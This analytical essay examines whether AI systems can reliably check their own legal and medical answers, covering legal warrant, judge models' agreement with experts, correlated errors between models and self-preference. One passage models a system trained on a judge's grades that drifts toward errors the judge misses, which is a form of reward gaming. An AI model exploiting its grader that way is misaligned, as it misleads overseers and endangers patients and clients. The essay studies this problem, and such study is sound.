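In law, a true statement about a rule can still mislead the person who relies on it. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. Someone told on day 40 that the limit is 30 days might abandon an appeal they could still bring.

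Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that developers should measure hallucination in law as a failure of warrant, meaning authority that licenses the claim. A claim has warrant if its source meets five conditions:

1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the forum (the court or agency that will decide), and the procedural stage.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
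5. It has the status that the system gives it, so that a dissent or an agency's FAQ page does not pass for binding law.

This test would apply only to claims that could change what a person does, such as a deadline. The 30-day answer fails the test because the rule it relies on does not apply to a case against a federal agency.

A real judgment can also hold the opposite of the claim it is cited for. In *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004), the US Supreme Court considered whether a bankruptcy deadline was jurisdictional, which would have let a party object to a late filing at any stage. The Court held that it was not, so a lawyer who cited the case to show that the deadline is jurisdictional would misstate its holding. The danger is realistic, since Taranukhin and Shwartz based one of their test questions on published audits in which legal research tools overstated what bankruptcy sources establish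 on this issue.

A support check that reads the whole judgment should catch this mistake. But judges describe the arguments they reject, and the opinion in *Kontrick* sets out the debtor's argument that the deadline was jurisdictional. A system that cuts judgments into passages might retrieve only that part. The claim would then appear supported, although the rest of the judgment contradicts it.

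An overruled precedent is harder to detect, because the law changes while the text of the judgment stays the same. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states could not place an undue burden on access to abortion before a fetus was viable. For thirty years, an answer that cited *Casey* for this rule was correct. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in June 2022, and the same answer has been wrong since.

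Taranukhin and Shwartz respond to the objection that lawyers disagree too much to label warrant consistently. They argue that annotators should record the disagreement and that a system should get credit for reporting it. Even a losing argument can have warrant if the system presents it as an argument, states the current law accurately, and discloses the authority against it.

Their evidence is limited. They wrote 18 answers to six deliberately difficult questions and labelled 42 pairs of claims and authorities. This shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often real systems fail. They accept that their case would weaken if warrant scores rarely changed the results of existing tests.

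The need for expert time matters more for the second premise. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first test set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. A judge model could propose labels with less effort, but they want experts to confirm the labels on high-risk claims, because judge models share the weaknesses of the systems they grade. If they are right, checking for warrant still requires experts, who should be unnecessary under the second premise.

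### Counterparts in medicine and science

Doctors, like lawyers, need to know whether a recommendation comes from a current guideline, one that has since been replaced, or a report on a single patient. They also need to know whether the people studied resemble their patient in age, pregnancy or kidney function.

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found failures of this kind in OpenEvidence, a popular AI search tool for doctors. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), OpenEvidence made mistakes in dosing recommendations for a heart medication and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

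In science, whether a supported answer is right also depends on whether other researchers have replicated the result, whether it holds beyond the species or conditions of the original experiment, and whether the journal has retracted the paper. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT described one study as "the most directly relevant" and did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Asked about a protein called TIGIT and the immune response, it recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. These were single queries, and McIntosh and Agrawal don't say whether ChatGPT searched the web, so the examples don't show how often retrieval systems make this mistake.

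A supreme court's ruling largely settles what the law is in its jurisdiction, so a legal claim with full warrant will usually be correct. But a medical guideline can be current and apply to the patient, yet recommend a treatment that later trials show to be harmful. In medicine and science, warrant therefore means that a careful professional would be justified in relying on the source. This standard is lower than correctness, but it seems fair for a machine because people hold doctors to the same one.

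### What a check against retrieved passages can detect

Checking an answer against the retrieved passages works best on claims that go beyond their sources. The check can flag a citation that matches no retrieved document, a dose that differs from the one in the passage, or the word "safest" where the source gives only a standard dose. It can also flag passages that contradict each other.

Some judge models are instructed to check only whether the source supports an answer. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the judge must reject any detail missing from the source document, "even a plausible one", and must not use outside knowledge. It therefore has to accept a false claim if the document contains it.

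A grader that checks an answer only against the retrieved passage cannot detect what the search missed. Suppose it receives a question about abortion law, a passage from *Casey* and an answer based on that passage. Its input is the same in 2021 as in 2023, so it has no basis for giving a different grade, but "correct" would be the wrong grade in 2023 because *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* in 2022. Only information from outside the passage can distinguish the two years. The grader might have learned about *Dobbs* in training, but then the check depends on the model's recall, which is likely to be least reliable for a ruling from last month.

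Sometimes the retrieved passages indicate that relevant material is missing. The 30-day appeal rule refers to its exceptions by number, so a careful grader could notice the references and search for the exceptions. But *Casey* contains no reference to the judgment that overruled it, which came thirty years later.

The search can also fail to retrieve such clues. In an improved version of their system, Kim and colleagues had the model reason about a case first, then used that reasoning as the search query. This helped overall, but in one case the model first guessed parvovirus, a viral infection, when the evidence it needed concerned ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial disease. The search used the wrong guess and missed that evidence. A grader could still find support for parvovirus in the retrieved passages, because the guess had determined which passages it saw.

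Defenders of the second premise can reply that a system could search again, look up each judgment in a citator (a service that records how later courts have treated it), and look up each paper in a database of retractions. This reply is strong for retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) checked 145 retracted papers in a large collection of scientific papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so no search within it could have revealed the problem. But OpenAlex, a public index of research, flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in a random sample. The sample included only papers retracted at least two years earlier, so coverage of recent retractions may be worse.

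Such a lookup would also do much better than a model's memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. Each model was wrong about more than 80% of the articles, claiming they had not been retracted.

More searching has a less certain effect. Li and colleagues added court case search to a model that could already search Chinese statutes. The model found more authorities, and its score for legal evidence rose from 0.34 to 0.49. But it used them less reliably, and its score for trustworthy citations fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Adding web search as well lowered the evidence score to 0.42 and barely changed the citation score.

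Citators and retraction databases also depend on expert feedback, since they record decisions that judges and journal editors have already made. They help only with formal events such as an overruling or a retraction. They do not record that a particular client's opponent is a federal agency, or that a drug trial excluded patients like the one being treated. Finding such problems requires comparing the source with the facts of the case, which an autonomous system leaves to a model.

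## Can a model judge expert work, including its own?

The argument's third premise is that a model can check its own work. It combines two claims: that a model can tell good work from bad in an expert field, and that it can still do so when the work is its own. Researchers usually test the first claim by having a judge model and human experts grade the same answers, then comparing the grades.

### Measuring agreement with experts

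The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of answers that the judge and the expert grade alike. It overstates the judge's reliability when most answers are good. Suppose a doctor and a judge model each grade 100 answers and each pass 90. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, so they agree on 90% of the answers, but the judge passed 5 of the 10 that the doctor failed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

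κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82% of them. Kappa in the example is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

### Judge models and doctors

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Only 13 reported an agreement rate between judge models and experts, with a median of 0.83 and a range of 0.66 to 0.96. Ten reported kappa, with a median of 0.78.

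These figures may be optimistic because they come from the studies that made the comparison. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies and found that 13 involved no human experts. The other 36 had a median of three.

Agreement depends heavily on the task. In the smaller review, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured medical documents but from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The highest agreement in the larger review came from four models that jointly scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. The lowest came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a medical term matched a database entry exactly, was too broad, was too narrow, or was unrelated.

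One of the better results comes from a task close to what a self-evaluating retrieval system does. Researchers broke summaries of patients' hospital stays into 13,290 statements, and a judge model checked them against the patients' records. The model agreed with experts on 89% of the statements. This is good evidence that a model can check whether a source supports a statement, at least when it has been given the right source.

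Most of the evidence comes from conditions that are easier than, or different from, those a self-evaluating retrieval system would face. Only 6 of the 134 studies had the judge work from retrieved material such as guidelines or patient records. Judges can also fail when an error is small. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts, and its agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts to 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered.

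*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that physicians gave to answers about clinical cases. Eight models scored the same answers, using the same published marking schemes as the physicians. The table gives the best model for each of five tasks.

| Cases | Agreement between physicians | Best judge's agreement with physicians |
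|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The best judge matched the physicians on three tasks, but no single model did so on all five. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians on no more than 30% of answers, while Gemini agreed on 68%. A hospital could not correct a judge by making it uniformly stricter or more lenient, because the same judge can be too harsh on one task and too generous on another. Of the three leading models, Claude was the harshest on the published puzzles and the most generous on the emergency cases. A hospital would need physicians' scores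 to detect such differences.

Models can learn to grade better from expert feedback. After training on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, a much smaller model matched the physicians on three tasks and reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading.

Such a judge also learns the physicians' marking habits, so it can agree closely with them and still give high marks to weak reasoning. It gave GPT-5 credit on 42% of the published puzzles after GPT-5 had read roughly the first 40 words, because the marking rule accepted the right diagnosis anywhere in a list of ten. Buckley and colleagues suspect that some marking schemes reward good guesses.

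Model judges do worse without a marking scheme. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems. The questions came from doctors at work and matched the physicians' specialties. Three of the systems, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the same pairs.

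The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare each model's ranking of the systems with the specialists' ranking. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. Gemini scored 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. If there were no ties, GPT-5.5 put only about 40% of the pairs in the specialists' order. A jury combining the models scored −0.067, lower than Gemini or Claude alone.

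The judges did generally agree with the specialists about which system was best. Four systems also make only six pairs, so a single swap changes the score a lot. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the four systems, conducted the survey, but independent researchers analysed it. The result is more useful as a warning about open-ended judging than as a ranking of judges.

### When the experts disagree

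The specialists in that study did not agree closely with each other either. Kappa, calculated with partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated and was only 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify.

When experts disagree in this way, a judge's score depends on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. In one study in the larger review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. A reader who sees only the 83% figure might think the judge is ready for use.

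Disagreement among experts also limits how well any judge can score. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests, a jury of models scored 0.47 on a measure of consistency with clinicians, while clinicians scored 0.43 with each other. HealthBench, another medical test, gave a similar result. On such tasks, it would be unfair to reject a judge for disagreeing with a doctor about as often as another doctor would.

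However, equal agreement does not make the two interchangeable. When two doctors disagree, a hospital can ask a third, who may notice what the others missed. A judge model has the same weaknesses every time it grades an answer. If it is wrong about how kidney disease changes the dose of a drug, it may approve the same mistake for thousands of patients.

### Judge models and lawyers

In law, judge models have agreed more closely with experts, helped by detailed marking schemes. Before using a judge model for their legal benchmark, Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three models mark 341 items from 45 answers. The models agreed with the attorney majority on 86.5% to 87.4% of items, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.73. Agreement among the attorneys was 83.4%, with a kappa of 0.64.

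The models may not have beaten the attorneys. The paper describes the 83.4% in one place as agreement with the majority and in another as agreement between pairs of attorneys. If it is agreement between pairs, the three attorneys must have been unanimous on about 75% of items and split two to one on the rest. Each attorney then agreed with the majority on about 92% of items on average, although this figure is inflated because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority. By the same reasoning, the chosen judge would have agreed with a single attorney on between 79% and 88% of items, so it was probably about as reliable as one attorney.

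That is still a strong result, but the attorneys had written the criteria for each question in advance, so the judge only had to decide whether an answer met them. A self-evaluating system receives a new question without any criteria.

The agreement rate combines two kinds of mistake by the chosen judge, GPT-5.4. Of all items, it passed 5.6% that the attorneys failed and failed 7.0% that they passed. The attorneys failed about 32% of items, so the judge caught about 83% of the failures and rejected about 10% of the items they passed.

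### Finding false citations

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how well machines check legal citations, using 1,300 excerpts. Most came from real appeal briefs, in half of which the researchers had planted errors. The rest were model-written statements about court cases. The errors were of five types: a case that does not exist, a case name that does not match its reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a claim that the case does not support.

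The researchers ran the checkers on a test set of 390 excerpts. GPT-5, with access to a legal database and web search, had a recall of 84.4%, meaning that it found that share of the errors. Its precision was 40.8%, meaning that only that share of its warnings was right. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55

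For every 100 errors, GPT-5 found 84 and raised more than 120 false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 63 with the Opus 4.8 model but raised only about 20 false alarms, for an F1 score of 68.8%.

The better choice depends on the use, even though Claude Code has the higher F1 score. A law clerk who can dismiss a false alarm in a minute might prefer GPT-5, because a missed error could end up in a judgment. With nobody to dismiss false alarms, an autonomous system might delete good authorities or keep searching for problems that do not exist. If errors are rarer in ordinary filings than in the test, false alarms would also make up a larger share of the warnings.

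Some of the difficulty came from limited access to court opinions. The test set contained 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 also caught only about 53% of wrong page numbers, and free copies of judgments often lack the official page numbers. Better access would help with both problems. The checkers also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes in briefs lawyers filed before 2022, so they can catch errors that lawyers miss.

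### How many accepted answers are wrong

A self-evaluating system gives its users the answers that its judge accepts. To find out how many of these are wrong, one needs three numbers: the share of answers that are wrong before checking (e), the share of those errors that the judge catches (r), and the share of right answers that it wrongly rejects (f). Then:

error rate among accepted answers = e(1 − r) ÷ [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

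The error rate among accepted answers is the number of wrong answers the judge accepts divided by the total number it accepts. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge rejects 10% of the right ones, it accepts 720 right answers. If it catches 84% of the wrong answers, it accepts the other 32, so the error rate is 32 out of 752, or 4.3%. If it catches only 40%, it accepts 120 wrong answers, and the error rate is 120 out of 840, or 14.3%.

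The table adds two more judges for comparison, all with 20% of answers wrong at the start.

| Errors caught (r) | Right answers rejected (f) | Agreement with the truth | Kappa | Answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 10% | 89% | 0.68 | 75% | 4.3% |
| 84% | 40% | 65% | 0.29 | 51% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 10% | 80% | 0.32 | 84% | 14.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 0 | 100% | 20% |

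The judge in the last row accepts every answer, yet it has the same agreement rate as the judge that catches 40% of errors. The judge with 65% agreement leaves fewer than half as many errors among its accepted answers as either of them. A median agreement of 0.83 is therefore a poor guide to how many errors would reach a patient or client. Kappa shows that the judge that accepts everything is useless, but it still ranks the judge with 65% agreement slightly below the one that catches 40% of errors.

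False alarms mostly affect how useful a system is. The 40% in the second row is a rough estimate of GPT-5's false-alarm rate when checking citations, and it assumes that each false alarm concerned a different citation. A system with that rate would be fairly safe, but it would discard 320 correct answers in every 1,000 answers.

The reliability of accepted answers also depends on how often the original answers are wrong. The best system in the legal benchmark failed 57% of questions. At that failure rate, even a judge that caught 84% of errors and rejected 10% of right answers would leave 19% of accepted answers wrong.

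Many of these systems try again after each rejection, which has a similar weakness on hard questions. Suppose a model answers a certain question wrongly 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent. With the same judge, the first answer accepted would be wrong 42% of the time. The judge would reject most wrong answers, but the model would produce so many that some would still be accepted.

### When the work is the model's own

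The 84% figure comes from errors that researchers planted or other models made. A model's own errors may be harder for it to catch, because whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. In the SIM-RAG experiments, for example, a small separate critic judged GPT-4's drafts better than GPT-4 did on questions that needed several documents.

Ateia and Kruschwitz ran their self-criticism experiment at the 2025 round of BioASQ, a biomedical competition with four batches of questions. They entered Gemini 2.0 Flash and one of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini or o4-mini. Each pair of runs used the same model, once with self-criticism and once without, so a difference in score should mostly reflect the self-criticism.

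The overall result is mixed, but in the score tables the effect of self-criticism varies with the passages the models used. When they worked only from passages they had found themselves, self-criticism lowered the score in 16 of 24 pairs, raised it in 6 and left it unchanged in 2. These pairs covered yes-or-no questions, short factual answers and lists. When the models also had reference passages from the competition's organisers, self-criticism raised the score in 16 of another 24 pairs, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 1.

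This suggests that a model criticises its work better when somebody else has already found good evidence, which is help that an autonomous system lacks. The evidence is only suggestive because the scores were preliminary and some batches had only about 20 questions of a given type, so one or two answers could decide a comparison. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better critics.

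Self-criticism of search queries was no more reliable. It lowered Gemini's score for finding documents in all four batches. The reasoning models (DeepSeek's in the first batch, OpenAI's in the others) improved in two batches and got worse in two. Giving Gemini ten examples of successful queries usually worked better. A stronger critic did not necessarily help either. In a preliminary trial, GPT-4o-mini's score on yes-or-no questions fell from 0.911 to 0.833 when it revised its answers, whether the feedback came from itself or from the more capable o3.

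### Why a different model may not be independent

One remedy is to have another company's model do the grading, but this works well only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 71 models that had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that erred at random would have chosen the same one a third of the time.

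Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. If a hospital replaces both its writing model and its judge with better ones, it may get fewer errors overall, but the two models may share a larger proportion of the remaining errors.

The researchers also used some models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key for grading other models. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it gave the same answer itself. The judges consistently overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

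Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same problem when judges marked written answers without an answer key. They measured how similar two models' answers were with a version of the kappa formula, which corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors were independent.

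Nine language models judged the answers of a large set of models. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. The larger Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1, which another company made. Llama had scored higher than the smaller Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct compared to 41%.

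Models could agree on some wrong answers simply because those answers look plausible. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by using other models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was and how plausible each wrong option looked. Among 18 models from six families, some pairs still failed together more often than these estimates predicted. The more a judge's failures overlapped with another model's, the more it tended to approve that model's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5.

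Shared mistakes lower r in the formula. Suppose a judge would normally catch 84% of errors, but about half of the errors come from a misconception it shares with the writing model, and it catches none of those. It would then catch only about 40% overall. If 20% of answers were wrong and the judge rejected 10% of right answers, the error rate among accepted answers would rise from roughly 4% to 14%. Testing the judge on planted errors, or on an unrelated model's errors, might not reveal the change.

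The problem is easy to overlook in medicine. In the smaller healthcare review by Li and colleagues, 27 of 49 studies used only GPT models as judges, and just two tested whether judges favoured their own output. Having several judges vote does not help much if they all make the same mistake. Kuai and colleagues raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote by giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with those of the other judges or of the model under review. But they needed questions with known answers to measure the overlap.

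### Whether models favour their own answers

Self-preference is a separate problem from shared mistakes. A judge could detect that two answers are equally good and still favour the one in its own style. Evidence conflicts on how often this happens.

Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference when they tested three leading models on four of their clinical tasks. In the legal calibration, Drozdov and colleagues found no leniency by model judges towards their own family, and each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own provider's models. But Feng and colleagues found marked self-preference in GPT-5.5, especially when it judged accuracy and usefulness to clinicians.

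The grading method may explain part of the difference. The clinical and legal judges that showed no bias followed detailed marking schemes, whereas GPT-5.5 only picked the better of two answers. A criterion such as "cites the controlling statute" leaves less room for a preference about style. Other differences between the studies, such as the models and questions, could also matter.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Two outside models scored answers from 20 models on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated scores within 0.25 of each other as equal. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer over one with an equal score, compared with a baseline that excluded its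 own answers.

More capable models were often no fairer, and some were good at recognising quality yet strongly biased towards their own answers. Having models compare answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, which fits the idea that marking schemes help. But models decided which answers counted as equal, and they were tested on general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the same reduction may not hold for legal memos.

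A marking scheme also does little to catch mistakes that the writing model and its judge share. If both wrongly treat a drug as safe in pregnancy, the judge may apply the criterion "recommends a safe drug" and still pass the wrong answer.

### Training on one's own grades

When a developer trains a model on a judge's grades, the accepted answers become more probable, whether the judge accepted them because they were right or because of other features. Over time, the model can learn to produce whatever answers the judge tends to accept, right or wrong.

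A simplified example shows how a judge's marks can differ from accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Two answers are right, three contain a mistake that the judge also makes, and three contain other mistakes. The judge accepts 90% of right answers, all answers with the shared mistake, and none of the others. In each round of training, the model learns to give each kind of answer in proportion to its share of the accepted answers.

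The first round raises accuracy from 25% to about 38% by removing the obvious mistakes. After that, the shared mistake has a small advantage over the right answer because the judge never rejects it. By the seventh round, accuracy is below 25%. After ten rounds it is 19%, while the share of answers the judge accepts has risen from 60% to 98%.

Real training is more complicated, and it can work even when the judge makes scattered mistakes, as the self-reward experiments on calculus showed. But a model could learn to exploit weaknesses in medical judges, as happened with the arithmetic puzzle. According to the larger review by Li and colleagues, these judges sometimes reward fluent writing despite factual errors and treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility. A model trained on such grades could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

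Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two models made different mistakes. A grader can correct the learner's mistakes when it has information the learner lacks. A frozen copy of the learner starts with the same knowledge and gaps, so it can correct fewer mistakes unless it can consult evidence the learner did not use.

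## Evidence from medicine

Kim and colleagues, in a study led from Yale, tested whether retrieval gives a model medical evidence that it lacks. Their results bear on premise 4, the claim that checking its own work makes a system's answers reliable enough for the field. Their basic system searched once and did not grade its own work, so its failures show what a self-evaluating system would have to correct.

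### Where conventional retrieval fails

The researchers took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 responses. Experts assessed the passages the search returned, then the passages the models cited, and finally the responses.

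Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any fact essential to the answer, and for 31% of questions none of them did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the essential facts. Coverage was 53.6% for patients' questions but 27.8% for exam questions, which describe a case and leave the reader to work out the diagnosis. The search program looks for text that resembles the question. If a case mentions fever, a rash and a camping trip, the program may return passages about fevers and rashes but miss the article on a tick-borne disease that settles the diagnosis, because the question doesn't mention the disease.

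The models then made poor use of what the search found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. The models also gave references that matched no retrieved passage. The researchers looked for a sample of these and could not verify the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's. If the sample is typical, more than a quarter of all of Llama's references were unverifiable, compared with under 2% of GPT-4o's.

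With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses in which every statement was factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Responses averaged about 20 statements, so a small change per statement becomes a larger one per response. The share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were factual fell by only 1.6 points. The six-point drop also represents only 12 of 200 responses, and experts agreed only moderately on what was factual. The study is therefore stronger evidence that conventional retrieval failed to help than that it did serious harm.

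Retrieval also seems to have made the models leave out facts they would otherwise have included. For essential facts that the search missed, Llama's completeness score was 46.7% without retrieval and 39.4% with it. When the search found the fact and Llama cited the passage, the score rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes. Part of the rise may be circular, since a model is more likely to cite a passage when its answer includes the fact. The fall is harder to explain away, because the same model included more of the missed facts without retrieval.

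### A better search

Kim and colleagues then changed the system to search with the model's initial reasoning about the question, as in the parvovirus case, and to remove passages that the filter trained on expert labels classed as irrelevant. They tested this pipeline on 2,374 exam-style questions from five public tests, 1,278 published cases from the JAMA medical journals, and 2,019 dermatology consultations from Yale's hospitals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the exam questions and JAMA cases, with the models in order of their accuracy without retrieval.

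| Model | Exam questions: no retrieval | Conventional | Improved | JAMA cases: no retrieval | Conventional | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | – | – | – |
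| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

Every model scored higher with the improved pipeline than with the conventional one. Compared with no retrieval, the improved pipeline helped the weakest model most and did not help the two strongest. Conventional retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score on the JAMA cases by 5.0 points, and the improved pipeline recovered most of that loss. Some of the smaller differences, such as GPT-4o's gain of 0.5 points on exam questions, could be due to chance.

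Most of the gain came from better queries, which, unlike the filter, did not need expert labels. On the exam questions, better queries alone added 4.8 points for the smaller Llama model, and better queries and the filter together added 6.6. For the larger Llama model, better queries accounted for 2.4 of the 2.6 points gained. This supports premise 4, because a model can write better queries without an expert's help.

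Grading the passages was harder. The filter does the same job as the grader in corrective retrieval, and even with expert training its F1 score was only 0.62. If its precision and recall were equal, it would discard 38% of the useful passages, and 38% of those it kept would be useless. Experts examined 27 of the JAMA cases and found that 36.3% of the passages cited under the improved pipeline were irrelevant. In 6 of the 27 cases, none of the search's top eight passages was relevant, compared with 5 cases under conventional retrieval.

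The dermatology records came closest to clinical work. Two dermatology residents, who did not know which method had produced which list, reviewed the smaller Llama model's suggested diagnoses for 40 patients. At least one of the top three suggestions was appropriate in 85% of cases with the improved pipeline, 75% with conventional retrieval and 72.5% without retrieval. But each approach's list left out a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases.

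With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The model was also small and did not see the patients' photographs, so a current model given the photographs might miss fewer. Still, a hospital that looked only at the share of appropriate suggestions would have seen an improvement and might have assumed that dangerous omissions had fallen too.

### Why stronger models gain less

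Retrieval corrects some of a model's wrong answers and makes some of its right ones wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that it corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. A model that gets 55 of 100 questions right without retrieval would gain 9 correct answers and lose about 3. A model that gets 85 right would gain 3 and lose about 4, so retrieval would make it slightly worse. At these rates, retrieval stops helping once a model is right 80% of the time without it.

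Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that strong models already contain much of the information in textbooks and well-known papers, so passages from these sources add little, while irrelevant passages can still cause errors. Models may also have memorised some of the public test questions, but removing the few questions that showed signs of memorisation did not materially change the results.

Self-grading could reduce the number of correct answers that retrieval turns wrong. If a grader cut that rate from 5% to 1% without discarding useful passages, the stronger model in the example would gain about two answers per hundred instead of losing one. That condition may be hard to meet, because GPT-4o was worse at recognising useful passages than the small filter trained on expert labels. A newer model may do better, but a hospital would need expert labels to find out.

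Kim and colleagues reply that retrieval still matters for strong models, because some information cannot be in their training data. A guideline may be a month old, a hospital may have its own antibiotic protocol, and a patient's records are private. Even an excellent model gets many such questions wrong without retrieval, so retrieval has many errors to correct and few correct answers to spoil. The argument is convincing, although their tests contained few such questions. They recommend comparing each system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search program, the documents or the intended use changes.

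### Do medical citations support their claims?

Retrieval could also be useful without improving accuracy if it let doctors check the answer. That depends on whether the cited sources support the claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, using a program called SourceCheckup. They asked seven models 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

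Between 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, yet about 30% of its statements lacked support. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that the automated checker agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. If every disagreement ran in the same direction, the true figure for GPT-4o could be as low as 18% or as high as 42%, and even the lower figure would be a serious problem.

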